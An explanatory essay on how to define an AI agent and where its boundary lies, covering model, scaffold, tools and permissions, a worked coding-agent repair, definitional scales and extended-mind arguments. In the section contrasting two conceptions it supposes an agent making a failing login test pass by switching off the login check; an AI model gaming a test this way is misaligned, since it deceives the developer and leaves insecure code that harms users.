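# What Counts as an AI Agent: Individual Agents, Whole Systems and the Boundary Between Them

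## The parts of an AI agent and the two ways of defining it

An AI agent is, loosely, an AI system that acts towards a goal without a person dictating each step. Researchers once used the word "agent" for robot vacuum cleaners and video game characters. Today it usually refers to systems that depend on a large language model, a trained network that produces text from an input. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview by an engineer at the French data protection authority, lists software development, online shopping and email management among the uses of these systems. Darous finds no universally accepted definition of the term.

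People use the word "agent" for a language model, a program that runs the model in a loop with tools, or hundreds of such programs working together. This loose usage reflects a disagreement about what an agent is. On one view, an agent is a discrete thing that an observer can distinguish from its tools and surroundings. On the other, agency belongs to a whole arrangement of models, software, tools and sometimes people. Both views concern the same parts, so this section describes those first.

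### The components

The model is a large file of numerical weights produced by training. It takes in text and puts out text. One set of weights can serve many users at once. Each running use is called an instance and has its own context, which is the text the model receives as input.

The scaffold, which many sources call the harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It composes the model's input, reads the output, carries out any action the output names, and ends the run. The model and scaffold often run on different computers. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), the model usually runs on a provider's server in a data centre, while the scaffold runs in a separate environment, which may be the user's own machine.

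Tools are functions that the scaffold can execute, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. A tool call is model output, in a prescribed format, that names one of these functions and supplies its inputs. Memory consists of the running record of the current session and files that persist from one session to the next. Permissions are rules that determine which tool calls run immediately, which wait for approval and which the scaffold refuses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes permissions from sandboxing, the technical restriction on which files and networks the agent's code can reach. Either can fail while the other works. For example, a program inside an intact sandbox can still delete files that nobody authorised it to delete.

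A sub-agent is an instance that another instance starts to do part of a task. The user sets the task and is often also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose an automated test of a software project's login code fails, and the developer asks a coding agent to fix it. *How the agent loop works*, part of the AI company Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, traces a request like this through four rounds of model output. The following version is slightly longer and includes a sub-agent and a human approval.

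1. The developer types "fix the failing login test". The scaffold places this sentence after a much longer text, which contains general instructions, descriptions of the tools, a file of notes about the project and the name of the working folder. It sends the whole text to the model.
2. The model outputs a tool call to run the tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the result (one failure) to the text, and sends everything to the model again.
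3. The model outputs calls to read two files, the test and the login code. The scaffold adds their contents.
4. The model outputs a call to start a sub-agent, whose task is to find every other place in the project that uses the faulty function. The scaffold opens a second instance with a fresh context, its own instructions and tools that can read but not write. This instance goes through its own loop of searches. Only its summary enters the first instance's context.
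5. The model outputs an edit to the login code. The permission rules require approval for edits, so the scaffold shows the proposed change to the developer and waits. The developer approves it, and the scaffold writes the file.
6. The model outputs a call to run the tests again. They pass.
7. The model outputs a short report with no tool call in it. The scaffold treats the absence of a tool call as the end of the loop.

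The model only produces text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into actions on a computer, such as opening a file or running a test. The model also does not keep the history between requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends the accumulated conversation with every request, so that each request stands alone. In such a design, the model can take account of step 2 at step 6 because the scaffold keeps a growing text of the earlier steps and sends it again.

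Whether the developer has to approve step 5 depends on a setting. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode, in which the program asks before editing files or running shell commands, and an automatic mode, in which a classifier (a filtering program) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start in the automatic mode, so under the default setting the classifier would probably have reviewed the step instead of the developer. If an action is refused, the run continues. The scaffold returns a rejection message as the result of the tool call, and the model typically outputs a different approach or a report that it could not proceed.

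### Removing one part at a time

A simple way to see what each part contributes is to take it away and ask what becomes of the repair.

| Part taken away | What happens to the repair |
|---|---|
| Model | Nothing selects the next step. A fixed script could still run the tests, but somebody would have to write the fix into it beforehand. |
| Running record of the instance | Every request starts from the beginning, and the model has no test result to work from. |
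| Scaffold | The model's output names a command, and no program runs it. |
| Tools | The model can only produce text. The developer has to paste in the files and copy out the fix. |
| Memory files | The repair can still succeed, but without the project's conventions or notes from earlier sessions. |
| Permission rules | If the scaffold then allows everything, the edit goes straight into the file and nobody looks at it first. |
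| Sub-agent | The first instance does the search itself, and its context fills with material that it needs only once. |
| User | There is no task, and no person to approve the edit. |

Removing some parts of an agent stops the repair altogether, while removing others makes it slower, worse informed or less supervised. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and records the smallest form that each part takes. Sub-agents are optional, and Aider, one of the eleven, has none by design. The smallest scaffold, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of code. It has a loop, a prompt template, one tool that runs shell commands, a list of past messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its results on a standard test of software repair fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although these figures are self-reported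 and come from different models and dates. A model, a loop, a record of past messages and one tool seem to be enough for some kind of coding agent.

Taking a part away shows whether the repair depends on it, not whether it belongs to the agent, so it doesn't follow that these four things are the agent and the rest is equipment. The repair also depends on electricity, but nobody counts the power station as part of a coding agent. Conversely, a person who loses a hand has lost a part of themselves and is still an agent.

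### Degree, boundary and number

Three questions about the example are easy to confuse: how agentic the thing is, where it begins and ends, and how many such things there are.

Agenticness is a matter of degree. If the developer switches off the approval at step 5, many people would say that the agent has become more agentic, though the model and the tools are the same as before. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that writers use "more agentic" for at least four different changes: a stronger model, a richer scaffold, a longer task, and access to an environment where actions have greater consequences. None of these changes implies the others. For example, a model's strength does not determine what it has permission to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also distinguish agency, which is what an agent has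 the means to do, from autonomy, which is how far it operates without its user. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs unsupervised in the background all day, has little agency and a good deal of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

A score on any of these scales does not determine where the agent's boundary lies, because it could describe the model, the model with its scaffold, or both together with the developer watching. The file of project notes that the scaffold loads at step 1 is also hard to place. The developer wrote it, it sits in the project folder among the files that the agent works on, and it shapes every later step. One could call it part of the agent's memory or part of its environment, and how the system works does not determine which. Even the line between model and scaffold is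 slightly unclear, since developers train some models together with particular scaffolds, as Gertler and colleagues note.

The companies that build these products differ on whether "agent" means the model or the software around it. Bolin writes of "our agent (or 'harness')", meaning the software that queries the model and executes the tool calls. Anthropic writes that Claude chooses and decides, and explains that such phrases refer to the model, while the harness is the layer around it.

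It is also unclear how many agents took part in the repair, which involved two instances, one scaffold program, one session and one user. It involved either one model or two, because a sub-agent may run on a cheaper model than the instance that started it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a sub-agent as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window", which suggests two agents, but it also compares sub-agents to the browser tabs of a session, which suggests one. The session record can't be used to settle the question, because Anthropic's guide to sub-agents explains that the delegation appears there as one more tool call. From that record alone, the sub-agent at step 4 could be a search tool that returns well-written summaries.

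The three answers can vary separately. Removing the sub-agent would leave one fewer instance but wouldn't change how much control the developer has over the edit, while removing the approval step would reduce that control and leave the number of instances the same.

### Two conceptions of the agent

The individual-agent conception holds that agency belongs to a discrete entity. In the repair, the agent is whatever made the choices. The natural candidate is the first instance, the model running with its own context. The file reader and the test runner are its tools, the project is its environment, the sub-agent is a second agent or a tool, and the developer is its principal. On this conception, we can expect a definite answer to how many agents there were.

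The system-level conception attributes agency to the whole system rather than to any one part. On this view, the model and the scaffold repaired the test together, because the model produced only text and the scaffold could not work out the fix. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that adding a scaffold to a model may give the system a capacity that the bare model lacks. It is harder to decide whether the developer is part of the system. A narrow version of this conception includes only the software, while a wider version also includes the developer, who approved the edit.

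*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) distinguishes what an agent does (it takes in observations, keeps track of the task, acts and adapts) from the components engineers build it from. People who hold either conception can accept the same description of what the agent does in the repair, but they disagree about which of the components that description applies to.

The two conceptions differ most clearly when something goes wrong. Suppose the edit at step 5 makes the test pass by switching off the login check, and the developer approves it after a quick glance. On the individual-agent conception, the agent produced a bad edit and the developer separately failed to catch it. On the system-level conception, the whole system produced a false repair, and the causes include the model's output, the notes file, the way the screen displayed the change and the developer's haste.

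Both conceptions leave it unclear exactly what the agent is. If it is a discrete entity, it could be the weights or the instance. The weights existed before the repair and will exist after it, in use by thousands of other people, whereas the instance lasts only as long as its record. If the agent is the whole system, it is hard to say where that system ends, since the provider's servers also took part in the repair.

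### What a "pure agent" would be

If the individual-agent conception is right, we should be able to separate the agent, at least in thought, from everything that merely serves it. A "pure agent" would be an entity that remained an agent without any of its tools, software, environment or supervisors. The phrase is a label for this problem, not an established term.

Taken literally, the exercise reduces the coding agent to a file of numbers on a disk, which does nothing. Without tools, the model produces only text. Without the scaffold, there is no loop, and Gertler and colleagues note that a language model does not supply one by itself. Without a request, there is no input.

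A defender of the pure agent can reply that the test is unfair. A person locked in an empty room can do very little, but we still call that person an agent because they would act if somebody opened the door. Perhaps the model is also an agent that lacks only the means to act. Engineering practice gives this reply some support, because the model can be separated from the rest of the system. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a company preprint, describes a system that at some steps rewrites the scaffold while the weights stay fixed, and at others retrains the weights while the scaffold stays fixed. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because the person in the room goes on thinking, remembering and wanting to leave, while a model that receives no input has no activity of any kind. In a design like that of Codex, even the record of what the model was doing is kept elsewhere.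 One of the central questions in the dispute is whether something counts as an agent if it could act only when somebody supplied a loop, a memory and a task.

### Why the unit matters

Tests, logs, duties and liability all have to apply to something specific, so practical decisions about what counts as the agent cannot wait until the philosophical question is settled. *When Agents Fail* (2026) argues that a test score reflects the model and the scaffold jointly, rather than the model alone, which makes a failure hard to assign to either. A log that names only the model omits the permission rules in force at each step. It also omits changes to tools and settings, which some agents can make themselves during a run.

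Even a single product may use different units for different purposes. In Claude Code, each sub-agent has its own context and can have its own tools and permissions, as if it were a separate agent. But the spending limit in Anthropic's development kit applies to the whole session, including its sub-agents.

Duties divide along similar lines. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes controls on the model, controls on the agent system and human oversight in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In the repair, these could fall respectively to the company that trained the model, the company that wrote the scaffold and the developer who pressed "approve". Darous warns that when a system works across many services and actors, the responsibilities of each become harder to identify. If the faulty login code later lets an intruder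 in, the injured party will need to know which of the three to pursue, and the answer may depend on whether the agent was the model, the product or the whole arrangement, including the developer.

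## Definitions that list conditions and definitions that measure degrees

Some definitions list necessary and sufficient conditions for being an agent. Others name properties that a system can have to different degrees, without setting a threshold for being an agent. Computer scientists in the 1990s mostly listed conditions, and engineers who build agents still do. Since 2023, researchers concerned with harm and governance have mostly measured degrees. The choice has limited bearing on the boundary dispute, because a person can call something an agent, or say how agentic it is, without saying where it ends.

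### Sensors, goals and norms

The best-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). For them, an agent is anything that "can be viewed as" taking in its surroundings with sensors, such as a robot's camera, and changing them with effectors, such as its gripper. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) put this definition first among the seven they compare in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The definition is very broad. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Agents That Matter* that a thermostat would qualify, since it measures a room's temperature and switches the heating.

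Russell and Norvig's definition includes the thermostat, and they add ideas, such as autonomy, that distinguish one agent from another. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes a later edition of their textbook, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. By this measure, a thermostat is an agent with almost no autonomy, because its designer supplied the whole rule.

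The words "can be viewed as" leave the boundary to the observer. In the login repair, one observer could treat the model as the agent, with incoming text as perception and outgoing text as action. Another could count the file reader as a sensor and the file editor as an effector, so that the model and scaffold together are the agent and the project folder is the environment. Both would be applying the definition correctly. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward) also leaves the boundary open. It defines the agent as the learner and decision maker and the environment as everything outside the agent, but a reader must already have decided what is outside to use that definition.

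In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed a weak and a stronger definition of an agent, each a list of conditions. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) summarises both. Under the weak definition, an agent acts autonomously, interacts with other agents, perceives its environment and responds in good time, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger definition adds properties that we normally attribute to people: knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A thermostat fails even the weak definition because it neither interacts with other agents nor takes any initiative. The coding agent arguably meets it, if handing a search to a sub-agent counts as interaction. Whether it meets the stronger definition depends on whether a language model can believe or intend anything, which we can't determine by watching it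 repair a login test.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposes a definition to separate software agents from "just any program". Under this definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and so affects what it senses later. This last condition excludes many programs. For example, it excludes a program that converts photographs to black and white, because the program's output has no effect on the next photograph it receives. A thermostat qualifies because the heating it switches on changes the temperature it later measures.

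The word "own" is harder to apply, because a person set the thermostat's temperature and a developer typed the coding agent's task. If a goal set by someone else can count as an agent's own, both systems qualify. If it can't, the definition excludes both, along with almost every commercial product that people now call an agent.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set stricter conditions in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must define its own individuality, so that its own activity, and not an observer's choice, distinguishes it from its surroundings. It must be the active source of its interactions with its environment, a condition they call asymmetry. It must also regulate this activity according to norms, so that it can succeed or fail. A living cell is a natural example, because it builds and repairs the membrane separating it from its surroundings, and dies if it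 stops. The coding agent does nothing comparable, since programmers decided what belongs to the scaffold and what belongs to the project, and they could change that division. The conditions probably exclude every AI agent now on sale. They also make the boundary something an agent must achieve, whereas Russell and Norvig take it as given.

### Definitions for people who build agents

Engineers needed a definition they could check by reading code. *Building effective agents* (2024), by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, in which the programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance, from agents, in which the language model directs the process and chooses the tools. Both count as "agentic systems". A workflow version of the login repair would be a script that always runs the tests, passes any failure to the model, writes the returned code into the file and runs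 the tests again. It could use the same model, and on an easy bug it might well produce the same fix. The original is an agent because the model chose which files to read and when to stop. The distinction is a little blurred, since an agent's scaffold also fixes some things in advance, such as asking for approval before an edit.

Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives a shorter definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.) Willison, a programmer, had collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter. "Tools in a loop" is the cycle of tool calls and results in the login repair. "To achieve a goal" means that the loop has a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because another model may set it in systems with sub-agents.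 The definition doesn't require a separate memory because the record of earlier tool calls already serves as short-term memory.

This agreement extends only to people who build on language models. In October 2025, Willison noted that OpenAI was telling journalists an agent is a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". The company had also used the word for a browser automation feature in ChatGPT and for a programming kit that fits Willison's definition much better. In medicine, the review article *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) uses a stricter definition than OpenAI's. It requires an agentic system to pursue an explicit goal, plan, keep track of context, choose tools or actions, evaluate intermediate results and adapt. Using several agents, outside tools or a chain of model calls isn't enough by itself.

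Under the engineers' definitions, the model alone is not an agent, because weights on a disk have no loop and no tools. This suggests that the agent is a small system that includes the model. But the phrase "tools in a loop" doesn't specify whether that system also includes the developer who approves the edits or the server that runs the model.

### Degrees of agenticness

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, particularly in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another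 over time, or predicts far ahead. In their example, a person using a search engine for a literature review types the queries, opens the papers and writes up the notes. A more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic.

They chose the word "agency" to oppose the view that developers fully control how their systems behave, and they insist that it shifts no responsibility from people to machines. But they sometimes give a yes-or-no answer instead of a degree. They write that many factory robots are highly autonomous but "do not have agency", because they work within the confines of a factory and affect only the product they are making. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of deployed systems, also had to give a yes-or-no answer, and its test was a combination of the four properties "to some significant degree".

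A white paper from OpenAI introduced the scale that later writers cite most often in these discussions. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define agenticness as how far a system can reach difficult goals in complicated surroundings, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision. They divide it into four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers questions about both law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts texts into "law" and "programming".
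- Environmental complexity covers how many domains, parties and outside tools are involved, and over how long a period. A program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system reacts to the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than an automated system that follows fixed rules.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals without human intervention. A car that drives itself in certain circumstances has more of it than an ordinary car.

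Shavit and colleagues also name three parties who build and run such a system. The model developer trains the model and so broadly sets its capabilities. The system deployer builds and operates the larger system, including the standing instructions, the tools and the interface. The user starts a particular instance and gives it a goal. A company can have more than one role, and a role can be shared between companies. If a firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's service, OpenAI is both the model developer and a system deployer, the firm is also a system deployer, and the customer is the user.

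When they call agenticness "a property rather than a category", they are rejecting a sharp line between agents and other AI systems. This doesn't by itself support the system-level conception, because a discrete thing can have a property to a degree, as separate people can be more or less tall. Conversely, someone could hold that agency belongs to the whole arrangement of model, software and staff, and that such an arrangement either is an agent or isn't. A division of labour among three parties also doesn't show that agency is spread across them, just as making parts for a car doesn't make a firm one of its drivers.

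Kapoor and colleagues sort the factors used in existing definitions into three clusters rather than offer a new definition. The first covers the environment and goals, the second covers the user interface and supervision, and the third covers the system's design, such as whether it uses tools and whether the language model determines what happens next. These clusters describe different things. A design feature belongs to the software, supervision is a relation between the software and a person, and the complexity of an environment may be unrelated to how the agent was built.

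Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the most detailed scales, with levels from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. A version of the framework appeared in *Nature* as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026). They don't add the levels up. Each system gets a profile, and they work out four:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
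|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Efficacy combines two judgements: how much the agent can change its environment, and whether that environment is simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. Slight control over a physical environment and complete control over a simulated one both score level 3. The three types of environment don't fit a coding agent very well. If it deletes a company's customer database, the database isn't simulated, the agent hasn't acted through a person, and it hasn't moved a physical object in the ordinary sense. The same difficulty affects the score for Claude, which is described as acting mainly through people but also more directly through computer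 operations.

These scales also have minimum conditions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that an entity is not an agent if it has no goal or can't influence an environment. Yet at their lowest level of impact, they describe "an AI agent" that can only observe.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency and measure autonomy by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, and both sides plan and carry out tasks. At level 3 the agent takes the lead and consults the user for advice and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent reaches an obstacle or a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The coding agent that waits for approval of its edits is somewhere around level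 4. To show that developers can choose the level, Feng and colleagues describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and environment, would handle the same request at each level.

*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (2026) contains a three-level scale built on the opposite principle. It measures what an agent's design would let it do to its own set-up, regardless of what it is permitted to do or how it actually behaves. An agent that could rewrite its own configuration is at level 3 even if it has permission only for routine work. Permissions don't affect the level because nobody can guarantee that they will hold. A closely supervised agent could therefore be near the bottom of Feng's scale and at the top of this one. Feng's scale would be more useful to a company deciding how often to interrupt its users, and this one to a security team.

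### The argument that the term has been diluted

Bent argues that "agent" now covers so much that it obstructs research. Two papers at the same AI conference used the word in their titles, one for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions and the other for programs that learned games such as hide and seek through reinforcement learning. Benchmarks are inconsistent too, because each tests what its creators mean by the word. Bent expects the confusion to spread to public debate and policy. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". The evidence of damage is thin, though. Bent shows that the definitions differ, but doesn't report a failed replication or a bad law that resulted.

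The proposed remedy combines a list of conditions with a scale. A system must meet three minimum requirements to count as an agent at all:

- It must have a measurable effect on its environment, one that is meaningful and lasts.
- It must pursue goals through planning and action in several steps, adapting them to circumstances rather than optimising a fixed target.
- It must keep a representation of the state of its environment, update it, and carry it over from one interaction to the next.

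Systems that meet the minimum requirements are then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistency over time), learning and autonomy. Simple chatbots and basic classifiers don't meet the requirements, but a robot vacuum cleaner does. Bent calls language models with tools an edge case that depends on how the tools are connected.

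Bent considers the objection that a stricter definition would shut out useful research. He replies that the current broad definition does more harm than good, and that researchers can adopt the framework where they find it helpful. A more serious problem is that the requirements are hard to apply consistently. Bent excludes static expert systems (programs that reason from fixed rules) partly because they don't learn, but learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner can't learn from experience either. Bent also places a robotic arm that picks up parts from set locations at the threshold level of agenticness, whereas Chan and colleagues deny that similar factory robots have any agency.

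### Four systems under four definitions

The table applies four of these definitions to a thermostat, a chess engine (a program that chooses chess moves), a chatbot that can search the web, and the coding agent from the login repair.

| | Russell and Norvig | Willison | Minimum requirements of Bent | Scale of Shavit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent: it senses the temperature and switches the heating | Not an LLM agent: it has no language model | Not an agent: it follows one rule and plans nothing | Very low on three components, though it runs without supervision |
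| Chess engine | Agent: it takes in the position and produces a move | Not an LLM agent: it has no language model | Doubtful: it plans and tracks the position, but its goal never changes | Mixed: a hard goal and no help during play, but a single narrow environment |
| Chatbot with search | Agent: it takes in messages and web pages and sends out queries and replies | Agent, if the model chooses the searches and receives the results | Doubtful: a search changes little outside the conversation | Middling: it handles many kinds of question, but the user directs each turn |
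| Coding agent | Agent: it reads files and changes them | Agent: it calls tools until the tests pass | Agent: it alters the project, works in steps and keeps a record | High, and higher still with approvals switched off |

Only some of these verdicts come from the literature. Kapoor and colleagues give the verdict on the thermostat under the textbook definition, and Shavit and colleagues mention Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as an earlier generation of agentic system. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and a few could go the other way. The verdict on the chatbot is the most contestable, because it isn't clear whether persuading a person counts as affecting the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy of 2 for its influence on human thinking, while Bent says simple chatbots typically lack any meaningful effect on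 their environment.

All four definitions count the coding agent as an agent, but they differ on which parts of the system make up that agent. Under the textbook definition, it could be the model alone or the model with its scaffold. Under Willison's, it has to include the loop. Bent's third requirement excludes any system that processes each input without memory. In a design like that of OpenAI's Codex, the model works this way and the scaffold keeps the record, so the model meets the requirement only in combination with its scaffold.

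### Problems with the scales

Someone has to choose the four boundaries in a scale with five levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that one could measure impact by "empowerment", a number between 0 and 1 for how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. They divide the range above zero into thirds, called constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact, though nothing about the measure makes 0.33 a more natural boundary than 0.25.

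Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. In the test they sketch, the agent attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate falls below a threshold, a user gives it more and more help until it reaches the threshold. The least help that suffices determines the level. The level can change with the threshold. If an agent completes 70 per cent of the tasks alone and 90 per cent when someone approves its actions, it is level 5 with a threshold of 60 per cent and level 4 with a threshold of 80 per cent. The test is also hard to reconcile with their own view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. An agent that often fails, but that its developer built to run entirely unsupervised, would need a lot of help to reach the threshold and so would get a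 low level of autonomy.

These lines matter because people want to base policy on them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building systems at the top of the scale, particularly those that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. The coding agent routinely writes and executes code, so whether the proposal covers it depends on how tightly the permission rules and the sandbox constrain it, rather than on the model.

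Combining the dimensions is harder still. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, the Waymo car is ahead of Claude on autonomy and efficacy, behind on generality and level on goal complexity. The scores add up to 14 for Waymo and 13 for Claude. If generality counts double, they tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads by 19 to 18. Adding the scores is also questionable, because the step from level 1 to level 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. Keeping the scores separate, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do, avoids these problems, but then "more agentic" has a clear meaning only when one system scores at least as high as the other on every dimension.

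Scores on these scales also depend on where the agent is taken to stop. In the login repair, the model alone would score close to nothing on independent execution, since it can't carry out a single tool call. The model with its scaffold scores fairly high, but not as high as it would if the developer didn't have to approve edits. If the developer counts as part of the system, as the wider version of the system-level conception allows, the approval becomes an internal step and no outside supervision remains. The score then goes up, although a person still checks every edit. Shavit and colleagues plainly didn't intend this. Their component makes sense only if the human is outside the thing they are scoring, and the same is true of directness of impact in Chan and colleagues' list.

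A score for agenticness is of little use without a description of what was scored, because the profile of a single underlying model may "vary hugely" with its environment and tools, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would supply this description, since each would apply to a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and environment, and would need renewal if any of them changed. Feng and colleagues can specify what a certificate covers because they have already defined the agent as a "compound software system" and put the user outside it. Their five levels contain no argument against the view that only the model is the agent, or the view that the user is part of it.

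## Arguments for placing agency in one entity or in the whole system

Most definitions of an agent take its boundary for granted. Arguments about where to draw it come mainly from philosophy and the social sciences, and several predate language models. They began with questions about people and organisations, such as whether a notebook can be part of someone's memory or whether a company can have goals. Few are directly about agency. Some concern thinking and others concern what a system can accomplish, and a system might think or accomplish things without being an agent.

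### The navigation team and the notebook

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, a civilian scientist working for the US Navy, talked his way aboard a ship to study how its crew navigated. Some of the sailors took bearings on landmarks, while others recorded the bearings and plotted them on a chart. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats the whole team as the thing that does the thinking. The argument runs roughly as follows:

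1. Working out a ship's position from bearings is a cognitive task.
2. The team performs this task with its instruments and charts, and no member performs it alone.
3. How well the team performs depends on its organisation as well as on its members.
4. The team is therefore a cognitive system, with properties that we couldn't predict from knowing the members individually.

Hutchins supports the third step partly with a computer simulation of communities of neural networks, in which more communication didn't always produce better results. The login repair is similar. The sub-agent returns only a summary of its searches to the first instance. If the scaffold passed on the full record instead, the repair might go better or worse, even with the same model.

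The third step isn't enough to support the argument by itself. A traffic jam also depends on how the drivers are arranged, but it isn't a cognitive system. Even if the navigation team thinks, it may not be an agent, because it works out the ship's position while the captain decides where to go.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, apply similar reasoning to one person and their equipment. They argue that a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, before deciding where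 to put it. Clark and Chalmers count these rotations as part of the player's thinking.

Their better-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down new information in a notebook. He looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address, because his notebook entry and her memory explain the two walks in the same way. They conclude that Otto himself is "a coupling of biological organism and external resources".

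Four features of the notebook support this conclusion. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when its information is relevant, he can consult it easily, he automatically trusts what he reads there, and he consciously accepted each entry at some point. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

In a coding agent like Codex, the running record meets these standards well. The scaffold sends it with every request, and the model's output usually treats it as accurate. The notes file meets them slightly less well because the developer wrote it, and a web page found in a search meets them even less. By this reasoning, the record is part of the agent, the notes file probably is too, and the web page belongs to the environment.

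One objection is that real thinking has to be portable. On this view, which Clark and Chalmers call the Naked Mind, a mind is the package of abilities that a person can bring to any task, wherever they are. This closely resembles the idea of a pure agent. Clark and Chalmers reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed, and that brains also lose some of their abilities at times, as when people sleep or get drunk. The objection is stronger for language models in one respect, because developers routinely move a model from one scaffold to another, so the model really is a portable core. But it is also weaker, because an instance without its record is no different from any other use of the same weights, whereas Otto without his notebook is still a particular man who wants to see an exhibition.

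### Being connected and being a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think this reasoning confuses being connected to something with being part of it, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, the nerves that lead into a muscle are closely connected to it but aren't part of it. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* begins with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

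The objection works against anyone who counts the file reader as part of the coding agent merely because the agent uses it constantly. It works less well against the argument about Otto, which depends on what the notebook does for him as well as on how close it is. The joke also slightly misrepresents Clark and Chalmers, who don't claim that the notebook believes anything by itself, just as a single neuron doesn't believe anything by itself.

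Adams and Aizawa make a stronger argument when they ask what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition has to involve "nonderived" content, which doesn't depend on social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, and the words in Otto's notebook get their meaning similarly. We couldn't settle the meaning of a brain state by agreement, because we have no way to pick out the state we would be agreeing about.

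This test might separate a model from its notes file. The notes are in English, which gets its meaning from convention, whereas no developer decided what each pattern of activity inside the model should mean. But this would show only that any meaning in those patterns doesn't come from convention, not that they have any.

Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information on different principles from consumer electronics. As evidence, they say that brains can process language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while devices such as phones and personal computers can't. Phones can now do both, so this evidence no longer holds, although they could still work on different principles from brains. Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as cognitive. Without one, their objection leaves the argument about Otto incomplete but doesn't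 refute its conclusion.

### Group agents and unity of goals

We often say that a company wants to expand or that a court believes a witness. List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group Agency* that some groups really are agents, over and above their members. They define an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states specifying how it requires things to be, and the capacity to process both and intervene when the two don't match. This definition doesn't require an agent to have a single body or brain.

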